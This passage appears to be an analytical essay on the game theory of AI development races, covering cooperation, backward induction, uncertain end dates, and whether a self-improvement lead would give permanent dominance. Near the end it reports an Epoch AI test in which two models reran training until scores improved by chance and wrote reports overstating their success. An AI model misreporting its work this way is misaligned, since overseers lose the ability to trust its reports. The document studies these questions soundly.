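Restraint is still worth 30, so defection is worth more once q, the chance of the prize, exceeds 16/81, or about 0.20. Defection is worth 22.1 when q is 10% and 38.3 when it is 30%. Without the prize, a defector gains 2 at once and then loses 18 through punishment. Each percentage point of q reduces that later loss by 0.81, so at about 20% the loss falls to 2, the same size as the immediate gain.

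The payoff of 10 is an assumption, and a smaller prize would be less tempting. If the winner got 6 a round, the two sides' combined payoff under mutual restraint, the limit on q would rise to about 0.36. With 4 a round, it would rise to about 0.59. A prize that faded over time would also raise the limit.

In the ordinary game, patience was the main support for restraint, and any discount factor of at least 0.5 was enough. With the prize, restraint holds only if

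q ≤ (4δ − 2)/(9δ).

| Discount factor | Highest chance of the prize at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| approaching 1 | 0.22 (exactly 2/9) |

Perfectly patient rivals could keep cooperating at only a slightly higher chance of the prize than rivals with a discount factor of 0.9. Patience makes a side care more about the cooperation it would lose by defecting, but also more about the prize it might win, because both last forever. Very patient sides compare only the long-run averages, which are 3 a round for restraint and 1 + 9q for defection, where q is the chance of winning the prize. The two are equal when q is 2/9.

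Above that point, patience makes defection more attractive. With a 30% chance of the prize, defection beats restraint by 2.7 at a discount factor of 0.5, by 8.3 at 0.9 and by about 71 at 0.99. A government that plans generations ahead would then have a stronger reason to race than a company focused on its next quarter.

### The last step itself

Suppose that A and B have reached the last step, where a side that races alone has an even chance of winning the permanent prize. A side that defects alone can then expect 14 in this round and 40.5 from later rounds, for a total of 54.5. The other side gets nothing in this round and has an even chance of getting 1 in every later round, which is worth 4.5.

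If both race, each gets 1 in the current round. Suppose half of such races end in a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, and each side wins a quarter. Mutual racing is then worth 1 + 9 × 0.25 × 10 = 23.5 to each side. The example includes no disasters when only one side races, on the assumption that a side without a competitor can be careful.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 30, 30 | 4.5, 54.5 |
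| **A races** | 54.5, 4.5 | 23.5, 23.5 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 23.5 instead of the 30 they would get if both held back. Repeating the game doesn't change this, because these totals already include every later round and any punishment still possible. The total of 30 is even generous to restraint, since it is calculated as if two sides that hold back now will do so forever.

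Fear is also a much stronger motive at the last step than in an ordinary round. A side that holds back against a racing rival loses only 1 point by doing so in an ordinary round, but 19 at the last step. Even a side with no wish to dominate anyone would therefore race if it expected the other to.

In this table, mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint only because of the disasters. Without them, each side would win half of the races, and racing would be worth an average of 46 to each. That is more than restraint is worth, because the winner's 10 a round exceeds what the two sides earn together by holding back. Neither side would want an agreement unless it disliked gambling for such high stakes.

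### One step earlier

Now put A and B one step short of the last step, and suppose first that outside progress will carry them there in the next round whatever they do. Both know that they will race when they arrive, and that this will be worth 23.5 to each. If both hold back now, each gets

3 + 0.9 × 23.5 = 24.15.

If A races alone, suppose that B catches up by the end of the round, so that the two still reach the last step level with each other. A then gets

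5 + 0.9 × 23.5 = 26.15.

If A races now, it gains 2 and loses nothing later, because the final race comes anyway. B can reason the same way, so both race. One round earlier they face the same choice with the same gain of 2, so cooperation unravels back to the start, as in the ten-round game.

Restraint becomes the better choice if the last step comes only when one side advances. Two sides that both halt can collect 3 a round forever, which is worth 30. A defector still gets 26.15, almost 4 less, because its advance starts the final race. Neither side could avoid that race in the first case. Here both can avoid it by staying where they are, and they have more reason to do so the worse the race would be.

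Another advantage of this halt is that neither side needs the resolve to punish a defector. Once one side has crossed the line, both are at the last step, where racing is in each side's own interest. No later halt can hold, because a lone defector at the last step would get a payoff of 54.5.

A halt two steps short depends more on resolve, even though it looks safer. If A defects there and B responds by racing to the end, A gets only about 24.9, compared with 30 from restraint. But after the defection, both sides would do better to halt again one step further on. If A expects B to agree to that, defection is worth 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, which is more than restraint. An early halt therefore protects the two sides only if each believes that defecting won't lead to another halt.

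Halting one step short also depends on the defector gaining no useful head start. In the example, each side wins 25% of final races. If defecting raised A's chance to 30%, with half of the races still ending in disaster, A would do better to break the halt. That is a small increase, and a defector would presumably break the halt to get ahead.

Outside progress is less of a threat as long as it is slow. Suppose that while both sides hold back, there is a chance h in each round that better chips or published algorithms carry both of them to the last step anyway. The value V of halting is then given by

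V = 3 + 0.9 × [(1 − h)V + 23.5h].

V, the value of cooperating, stays above the 26.15 from defecting as long as h, the chance that the last step arrives in a given round, is below about 0.16. At that rate, the last step would arrive after about six rounds on average, or three years if a round lasts six months. If outside progress is faster, the final race comes so soon that neither side gains enough from waiting.

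Cooperation therefore unravels only if the last step keeps getting easier while developers hold back. Two developers could agree to halt their own largest training runs, and their suppliers, other laboratories and published research could still make that step easier. A halt that also covered chips and algorithms would slow this progress much more. But Carlsmith warns that limits on algorithm research are hard to check, and hidden or uncontrolled progress in algorithms would shorten any halt as well as help a cheater.

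### How fast the rival can respond

Backward induction can even help rivals stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop. Stopping is final, and each firm sees at once when the other has stopped. Progress carries a risk of disaster for both, and beyond a certain level of technology, a firm would rather stop than continue alone. A firm that reaches this level can safely stop first because it knows the other will follow. So in every equilibrium, both firms stop at or before that level.

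A delay in learning that a rival has stopped can undo this. The firm that stops first falls behind until its rival finds out, so each would rather stop second. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Even with short delays, the firms may go somewhat past the level at which they would otherwise have stopped.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and firms can "pace" themselves by advancing their technology no faster than that. Under a grim-trigger strategy, firms race permanently once any firm stops pacing. If the risk is low enough for this threat to be credible, the strategy can sustain pacing forever if and only if each firm prefers mutual pacing to mutual racing. More patient firms find pacing easier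 to sustain.

By that test, restraint would survive at the last step in the running example, because 30 is more than 23.5. It fails in the example because a lone defector may win for good in the round before its rival can react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the rival sees at once that a firm has stopped pacing and races too, so the defector never gets more than the value of mutual racing. The model also has no permanent win, since a firm that falls behind earns less but can always catch up if the leader pauses.

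The same paper then lets firms hide new models for a fixed time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a cheater build a larger lead before anyone can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is below a certain limit. For rivals at the last step, restraint similarly depends on whether one side can make a secret lead permanent before the other notices and joins the race. If the other side could always join in time, defecting in the running example would bring only 23.5, and restraint would hold even at the last step.

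### Cartels in good years

Economists had studied a milder form of this temptation in cartels. Firms that jointly keep prices high are repeatedly tempted to take each other's customers by charging a little less, though doing so risks a price war. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) examines how this temptation changes as demand rises and falls. The gain from undercutting depends on current demand, while the punishment depends on expected future profits. A boom therefore increases the gain without changing the punishment.

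Suppose that two firms share a market, and that a price war to punish undercutting would cost each of them future profits worth 25 today. In a normal year each earns 10. A firm that slightly undercut the other would take the whole market and earn nearly 20, but the extra 10 isn't worth a price war. In a boom year each could earn 40 at the best joint price, but undercutting would then gain a firm nearly 40 more, which exceeds the 25 it would lose, so the price would not hold. In an earlier version of the argument, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), the firms lower their price until each earns only 25. They cooperate less in the boom so that cheating doesn't pay, and in the model neither firm ever carries out the punishment. This is harder in larger cartels, because a firm that undercuts takes the customers of all the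 others.

Rotemberg and Saloner saw signs of this pattern among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s. They also saw it in cement prices, which tended to fall in good times. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a later test on manufacturing industries, gives the model mixed support. It found little evidence of price wars in booms or recessions, but in industries with high profit margins, prices moved against the business cycle more than in other industries, as the model predicts.

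A boom tempts cartel members to cheat much as a permanent prize tempts AI rivals, but the boom passes, and afterward the other firms can punish a cheater as severely as ever. In the running example, a temporary boom would break restraint only if it raised a lone defector's payoff in one round from 5 to more than 21. The permanent prize breaks restraint with a one-in-five chance of success because it removes the punishment as well as adding to the gain. Cartels can also reduce the temptation as much as they like by adjusting a price, while AI rivals may have no such control over how much the last step is worth.

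### When a longer future favors conflict

Other economists had found that concern for the future can work against cooperation, as it does in the example when the chance of the prize is above 2/9. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) studied this with a two-period model in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* Each side divides its resources between production and arms, and the side with more arms takes a larger share of what the two produce. A larger share in the first period brings more resources in the second, so a side that cares more about the second period has more reason to arm in the first. The resources wasted on arms increase with the weight the sides give to the future, the growth rate of their resources, the amount they start with and the effectiveness of conflict. Faster growth would also make an early lead in self-improving AI very valuable.

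The result depends on what else the two sides can do. *Exchange, raiding, and the shadow of the future* (Hausken, 2008) uses a similar model in which they can trade as well as raid each other. As the future became more important, raiding in the first period decreased relative to the second. Early raiding takes effort away from the production that later resources depend on, and a side that raids also gives up some of the gains from trade. This is mildly encouraging for countries as economically connected as the United States and China, though neither model lets one side eliminate the other.

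*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) uses a model and an experiment in which one side can eliminate the other. Two sides compete for a prize in every round. They can split it peacefully, but each must then keep paying for arms to protect its share. They can also fight, which destroys part of the prize in the first round but removes the loser for good, so the winner takes the whole prize in later rounds and no longer needs arms. The longer the sides expect the game to last, the more attractive fighting becomes, because the destruction happens once while the saving on arms continues until the game ends. The winner also faces no later punishment from the loser, which has been eliminated.

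In the experiment, 72 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between "split" and "flip". The prize was 100 points a round, and each player spent 30 points on arms. If both chose to split, each earned 20 points a round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that. After the first round, the match continued with a fixed probability or ended. With these payoffs, flipping should become the better choice once the chance of another round exceeds one third.

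| Chance of another round | Average payoff from splitting | Average payoff from fighting | Participants who chose to fight | Matches settled peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities at the same university and found the opposite trend: players cooperated more when another round was more likely. Cheated players in that experiment could retaliate in the next round, whereas a beaten player in this one was out of the game.

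The experiment does not test the last step. In the two longer versions, fighting paid both players more on average than splitting, so those who fought were not giving up a deal that would have been better for both. Starting a fight also gave a player no advantage, because each had an even chance of winning whoever started it. And each player decided only once per match, so even a peaceful pair had no later behavior to reward or punish. The results show that many people will gamble on a permanent victory when the future is long enough, but they provide little evidence about whether the same people would give up a good arrangement to get it.

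The destructiveness of a fight also affects cooperation. *The Costs of Conflict*, by Smith, Houser and colleagues, reports a related experiment in which players first chose how heavily to arm. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when heavier arms made a fight more destructive than when the damage did not depend on arms. Players also cooperated more when arms were cheaper and they had more of them as a result. In the running example, a more damaging final race would likewise make halting one step short more attractive.

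### Shifts in power between states

Political scientists face the same difficulty in explaining war. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should usually be a settlement both prefer to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that states sometimes fail to reach it because of a commitment problem. No authority above them can enforce a promise, and a state that becomes stronger may have good reason to break the promises it made when it was weak.

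Suppose two states divide an income of 1 a round, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. A has an 80% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance from the next round on. War destroys a fifth of the income for good, and the winner takes the rest. Fighting today is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to A. If A waits, B will later have no reason to give it more than it could then get by fighting, which is 0.16 a round, worth 1.44 today. Even if B handed over all of the current income, A would have only 2.44, so it attacks now. B would be willing to promise A two thirds of the income forever, which would leave both better off than war, but A has no reason to believe B would keep that promise once A is weaker.

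Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds this mechanism behind three apparently different causes of war. A declining state may attack before its rival becomes too strong, a state may attack because striking first gives it a large advantage, or two states may fight over something that would change their future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938. In all three cases, large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. Similarly, the two sides race in the last step of the example even though both are certain of the payoffs. Openness between developers would help them catch cheating in time, but it would not by itself make a promise to share the prize believable.

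Powell's mechanism works the same way whether the shift in power comes from outside, as with unequal economic growth, or from something the states themselves concede. The source of the shift matters more for AI rivals, because they can agree not to take a step that would change the balance between them, and each can watch for signs that the other is taking it. Such an agreement cannot prevent a shift that will happen whatever they do.

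*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk that others would attack to prevent it. A side that expects to be left with 4.5 at the last step has a reason to act first, but the comparison has limits. In Powell's first case, the declining side breaks the peace out of fear, while in the AI example the side that expects to win may break it too. Companies also cannot start wars. And as McBride and Skaperdas point out, war in these models depends on a limit to what one side can pay the other at once. In the example above, B could keep the peace by handing over about five rounds' income immediately. A developer might similarly offer a rival shares in the company before the last step, since courts can enforce ownership inside a country,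 but no court could enforce such a deal between two governments.

### Sellers about to leave eBay

Online trade provides evidence from outside the laboratory, since a seller's record of good service is worth something only while the seller stays in business. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers' histories. After a seller's first negative feedback, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%, so buyers punished bad service. Just before leaving the site, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

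This is what the theory predicts if sellers who plan to leave stop making an effort because lost sales can no longer hurt them. But some of the final complaints may have led sellers to leave, rather than resulted from a plan to leave. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and a seller in financial trouble might first send goods late and then give up.

A departing seller is also in a much weaker position than a developer at the last step. It gains at most the profit on a few bad sales, and other sellers can stay in business. Its buyers usually don't know it is about to leave, so they keep trusting it and buying until the end. Rival developers and governments watch each other much more closely, and one that saw signs that a rival was nearing the last step would have reason to change its own behavior well before the rival took it.

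## Not knowing when the last step will come

No developer or government knows when the last step will come, and this may help them cooperate. Backward induction has to start from a known final round. If any round might be the last but none is certain to be, each side always has some future cooperation to lose.

### A chance of ending in every round

Suppose that after each round there is a chance h that the last step arrives and ordinary dealings between A and B end. An end that players cannot foresee works like discounting, as Salmi notes in *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024), so the discount factor of 0.9 falls to an effective 0.9 × (1 − h). Under grim trigger, restraint still holds if this is at least 0.5:

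0.9 × (1 − h) ≥ 0.5, which gives h ≤ 4/9, or about 0.44.

| Chance of ending (h) | Average number of rounds | Value of restraint | Value of defection | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end | 30.0 | 14.0 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 15.8 | 9.3 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 42% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.8 | restraint fails |

The last column gives the probability of a cooperative rival above which grim trigger is A's better plan, as in the ten-round game.

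Restraint unravels completely in a game of exactly ten rounds, but A and B can easily sustain it when ten rounds is just the average length. Restraint remains possible even when they expect little more than two rounds.

These sums leave out whatever A and B receive after the last step. The omission makes no difference as long as their earlier conduct does not affect what they receive, because including it would add the same amount to both values. If racing early improves a side's chances at the last step, the limit on h is lower. In the earlier example of a halt one step short, the limit was about 0.16 because a defector started the final race at once and so escaped the usual punishment.

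### When the chance rises

As AI systems improve, both sides may come to think the last step is more likely to arrive soon. A rising h can weaken restraint gradually, whereas a known date makes cooperation unravel completely. If both sides raise their estimate of h from 10% to 20%, restraint loses more than half its advantage over defection, and each side needs more trust in the other. But restraint can continue until the estimate reaches 44%.

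This is true only if the two sides don't foresee the increases. Suppose both know in advance that the chance of the game ending is 5% after each of the first seven rounds and 90% after every later one. From round 8 on, a point in the next round is worth only 0.09 now. Racing gains at least 1 point immediately, while even the most generous treatment that B could promise A in later rounds is worth only about 0.4. Both therefore race from round 8. Holding back in round 7 then brings no reward, so both race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Cooperation unravels back to round 1 even though nobody knows when the game will end. A slower increase has the same effect if both sides foresee that the chance will eventually reach such a level and stay there.

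Restraint is safer if neither side can foresee when the chance of an end will become too high. Suppose a breakthrough in any round could bring the last step so close that both sides would race from then on. Such a breakthrough counts as an end in the calculation because it stops the rewards for holding back. Restraint can survive if the combined chance of a breakthrough or an actual end stays below 0.44 in every round.

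### When the two sides disagree

A and B may also have different estimates of h. If a round lasts six months, h is 0.5 for an average wait of one year, 0.25 for two years, 0.1 for five and 0.05 for ten. Amodei's forecast at Davos of a year or two implies an h between 0.25 and 0.5, a range that includes the 0.44 limit, while Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years implies an h far below it. Neither was predicting the last step as defined here, but two developers could easily disagree about it by as much.

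If B thinks h is 0.5, it races. A may think h is only 0.1, but it will race too once it sees B racing, or sooner if it guesses what B believes.

A race can start when both estimates are below the limit. If A's estimate is 0.4, it needs to be 74% sure that B will hold back before it will do the same. If B's estimate might well be above 0.44, A can't be that sure, so it races. B can anticipate this and may therefore race at a somewhat lower estimate than A's.

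This process can stop before it reaches zero. Suppose each side has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the same h and races if that estimate is above a certain level. A side whose estimate is exactly at that level thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees an even chance that the rival will race. If the level is one third, the effective discount factor is 0.6. Grim trigger then earns 7.5 against a cooperative rival and 1.5 against a racing one, while racing earns 6.5 and 2.5. Both plans average 4.5, so a side at this level has no reason to prefer either. Small differences in private estimates can therefore lower the highest tolerable h from 0.44 to 0.33.

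### How little doubt theory requires

In theory, a very small doubt about the number of rounds can save cooperation. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, shows this for a game of finite length. The players know the length to within a fixed margin and very probably know it exactly. When they know it exactly, each also knows that the other knows it, and so on for a number of layers equal to a small fraction of the number of rounds.

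In a game of 1,000 rounds, that fraction might be 1%, which gives ten layers. Ten layers can take backward induction back about ten rounds, but reaching round 1 would take about a thousand layers. The remaining doubt is exponentially small, yet it is enough for an equilibrium close to full cooperation. Like the folk theorem, the result also allows many other outcomes, so it gives no reason to expect that players will find the cooperative one.

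Salmi's model is closer to the position of AI developers, because each player has information that the other lacks. Two partners work on a joint project that ends when either one leaves, and each knows only its own leaving date. A partner with two rounds left still cooperates, because the other probably plans to stay longer and will reward cooperation in the next round. It stops cooperating only in its final round. If the leaving dates are independent, the condition for cooperation is the same as when neither partner knows its own date. Cooperation would unravel from the start if each partner could also see the other's date.

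Cooperation becomes harder if the partners are likely to leave at the same time. If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, simple trigger strategies fail once the chance of a shared leaving date reaches 50%. Salmi shows that a more complicated strategy, in which players begin to defect at random as their dates approach, can keep average payoffs close to those of full cooperation in long games. This strategy works for nearly any correlation between leaving dates short of a perfect one.

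A developer that privately expected to reach the last step in two rounds might likewise hold back until then to avoid provoking its rival. But the comparison makes restraint look more likely than it is, because Salmi's partners gain nothing special when the project ends, while a developer may gain a permanent advantage by racing before its rival notices. Developers also use similar chips and read the same research, so one that sees the last step coming has good reason to think its rival sees it too.

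### Experiments with a hidden end

Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007), in *Time to Defect*, tested whether people cooperate when they know a game will end but have no commonly known last round. Each player received a number, and the match lasted as many rounds as the larger of the pair's two numbers. The numbers differed by five, and each player thought it equally likely that the other's was higher or lower. A player with the number 10 therefore knew that the match would last either 10 or 15 rounds.

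Both constant defection and cooperation until near the end are self-enforcing in this game. Many players kept cooperating past the round matching their own number. By round 11, a player with the number 10 could work out that the partner had 15 and that the match would end in round 15. But the partner thought the match might last until round 20, and so still had a reason to reward cooperation.

Players can also decline to learn when a game will end. In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* (Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues, 2019), 384 participants played matches of 7 to 17 rounds and could choose whether to know the exact length. Pairs that did not know the length cooperated more in the first and last rounds, and avoided the usual drop at the end. But their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the match, so they earned no more on average than informed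 pairs.

These matches come close to testing a rising h. If a match was still going, the chance that the current round was the last was 11% in round 7, 25% in round 14 and 50% in round 16, with a dip in between. Participants knew the limits and the general shape of these odds, but not the exact figures. The faster decline fits the idea that people grow wary once any round could be the last. The decline was especially sharp when players did not know whether their partner had also chosen ignorance. Because participants chose for themselves, some of the difference may come from the kind of people who prefer not to know.

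### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technological race. In each round, a company moved forward 1 step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely. Each match lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, and tied companies shared them.

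Unsafe development also earned more in each round. Two safe companies got 1 point each and two unsafe ones got 2 each. If only one developed unsafely, it got 2.4 and its rival 0.6. But at the end, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. Only a winner faced this risk, which was proportional to its share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

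Unlike in the running example, both companies do better in a single round if they both race than if they both hold back. Only the final risk can make restraint better for both. In a match of average length, two companies that always developed safely would expect 59 points each. Two that never did would expect 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. The two companies therefore had no common interest in restraint in the 10% version.

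The main regressions cover 338 participants. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, would affect their decisions. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both the 60% and 90% maximums, and 64% of the time in a version with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later.

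The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both companies had developed safely, the one further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a company's own unsafe choice, the pattern was, if anything, reversed. These analyses are exploratory, and the researchers warn against treating the associations as causal.

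The experiment could not have detected an endgame effect. From round 5 on, a player always expects four more rounds on average, so later changes in behavior cannot be a response to the end coming closer. Researchers could look for such an effect by raising the chance of ending during a match, or by comparing matches with different chances of ending, as Dal Bó did with the four-sided die.

The result about rivals still matters when the end is uncertain. If one side starts racing because its estimate of h is high, the other may follow even if its own estimate has not changed. One unsafe round can also decide the game, since a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize.

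### The same race played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven language models. In the first five rounds, unsafe development made up 17% of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33% of Claude Opus 5's and 54% of GPT-5.4-nano's. The three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time, and the human participants chose it 56% of the time.

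The people varied much more than these averages suggest. The researchers sorted the matches into eleven common patterns of play. Human matches fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe ones. The models also differed in how well the rival's last move predicted their next choice. In a statistical analysis, that move accounted for 51% of the predictive weight for Claude Sonnet 5 and 48% for humans, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano.

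All of these players faced the same rules and the same 20% chance of ending, so that chance alone does not determine how much they race. But the results, which Pham and colleagues call exploratory, may be a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. Describing a company's executive as risk-tolerant rather than risk-averse raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way. They checked comprehension in detail only for another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

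### What rivals can observe

Outside the laboratory, nobody announces h, so rivals have to estimate it from what developers disclose. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI reported that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. This average covers large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded in 79% of training-run checks but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

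A rival could draw very different conclusions from these figures. If it assumed the success rate would double again in seven months, it would expect a rate above 90% by mid-2027 and might think the last step was close. If it thought progress depended on the hardest tasks, it might estimate a much lower h.

Measures of how much work agents do are also hard to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that OpenAI has not shown a matching increase in scientific output. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also gained a lot of computing power, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a human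 to intervene at least once.

Even one developer's statements can seem to conflict. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. In November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, credited self-improvement with much of the lab's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, since AI can do a growing share of the work while overall progress stays on trend. But a rival would have to guess how much weight to give each.

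Developers see their own results first, and each may have reasons to exaggerate or play down its progress in public. Better shared measurements would reduce the danger that one side races because it misjudges what the other believes. But if those measurements let everyone predict precisely when the last step will come, they would also give developers a date from which to reason by backward induction. Salmi draws a similar lesson for organizations, which may do better to tell employees about coming changes privately.

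Fortune reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, able to set its own research questions, by March 2028. If its rivals regarded that system as the last step and were sure it would arrive on time, they would have reason to race well before then. A target that could slip by a year or more is less dangerous. Disclosing whether a developer is currently racing helps restraint more reliably than a shared forecast of when the race will end, because it exposes cheating without establishing when the last round will be.

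## Whether a self-improvement lead would be permanent

In the calculations so far, the winner of the last step keeps its prize forever. Behind that assumption are four separate claims:

1. AI systems that do AI research make that research go faster.
2. The developer that reaches this point first therefore pulls further ahead of its rivals.
3. A large enough lead in AI gives its owner military or economic dominance.
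4. The losers can never reverse that dominance.

People often treat these four claims as one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view in which any gap between the leader and the others "could only grow over time", so that even a small lead ends in dominance over the rest of the world. But each claim could be true and the next one false. Suppose a government thinks each claim is two-thirds likely if the ones before it are true. The chance of a permanent prize is then (2/3)⁴ = 16/81, or about 20%, which is the chance at which defection becomes as good as restraint in the running example. If the government thought each claim three-quarters likely, the chance would be 32% and it would race. If it thought each one-half likely, the chance would be 6%.

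### How strongly AI research feeds on itself

AI already helps build better AI. The dispute is over whether this feedback loop is strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

They measure models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By their estimates, raising a model's score by one point takes about a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by at least 15%, because the extra effort then produces enough efficiency to gain another point. If one point raises effort by less, each turn adds less than the one before, and the acceleration dies out.

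The actual figure seems to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average, so the recent figure could be higher. If the whole gain had come with the latest nine points, the loop would already have reached the threshold. The researchers think the effect is growing, and two of them write in a note for the evaluation organization METR (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

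The main reasons to doubt that a self-improvement lead would be permanent are limits on computing power and time. Extra AI researchers achieve little without the computing power to test their ideas, though the data do not settle how much this matters. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that research labor can easily substitute for computing power in one model of AI research, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of the most important experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard formula in which even an unlimited number of AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, though that would still turn a short lead into a very large one.

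Some steps also take time however many researchers there are, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026), like Amodei, gives chip manufacturing as an example. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds that many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and that a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work. If the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress explodes as in the simpler models. If the tools improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and below a certain rate of improvement, progress speeds up but does not keep accelerating.

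*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI can make a discovery in AI research without human help. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Each had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote reports that made their work look more successful and original than it was. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still did not fully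 match its method.

This is good evidence that AI could not yet do such research alone, though it comes from a single task. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, which requires only that AI make human researchers much more productive. Owen and Bye also stress that AI is improving quickly, and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Agents do well on some other tests, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that these cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers, while much AI research is open-ended and hard to check.

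### Followers can copy

Faster research at the leading developer widens its lead only if followers cannot keep up by copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying what the leader has found. With the paper's illustrative numbers, copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy.

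The same approach shows what happens if the leader keeps going. Suppose that the leader advances v units a month, the follower's own research adds a units, and imitation closes a tenth of the gap. The gap stops changing when

v = a + 0.1 × gap, which gives gap = 10 × (v − a).

If v is 5 and a is 1, the gap settles at 40 units, or eight months of the leader's progress. If self-improvement then makes the leader ten times as fast while the follower's own research stays at the same speed, the gap grows toward 490 units. That is about twelve times the original gap in capability, but still less than ten months of the leader's progress. Imitation can therefore limit the follower's delay even as the leader's advantage in capability grows much larger.

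Current leads are a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) covers models that anyone can download, most of which trail the best commercial ones, and counts the days since a publicly available commercial model first reached the same score. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights in November. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

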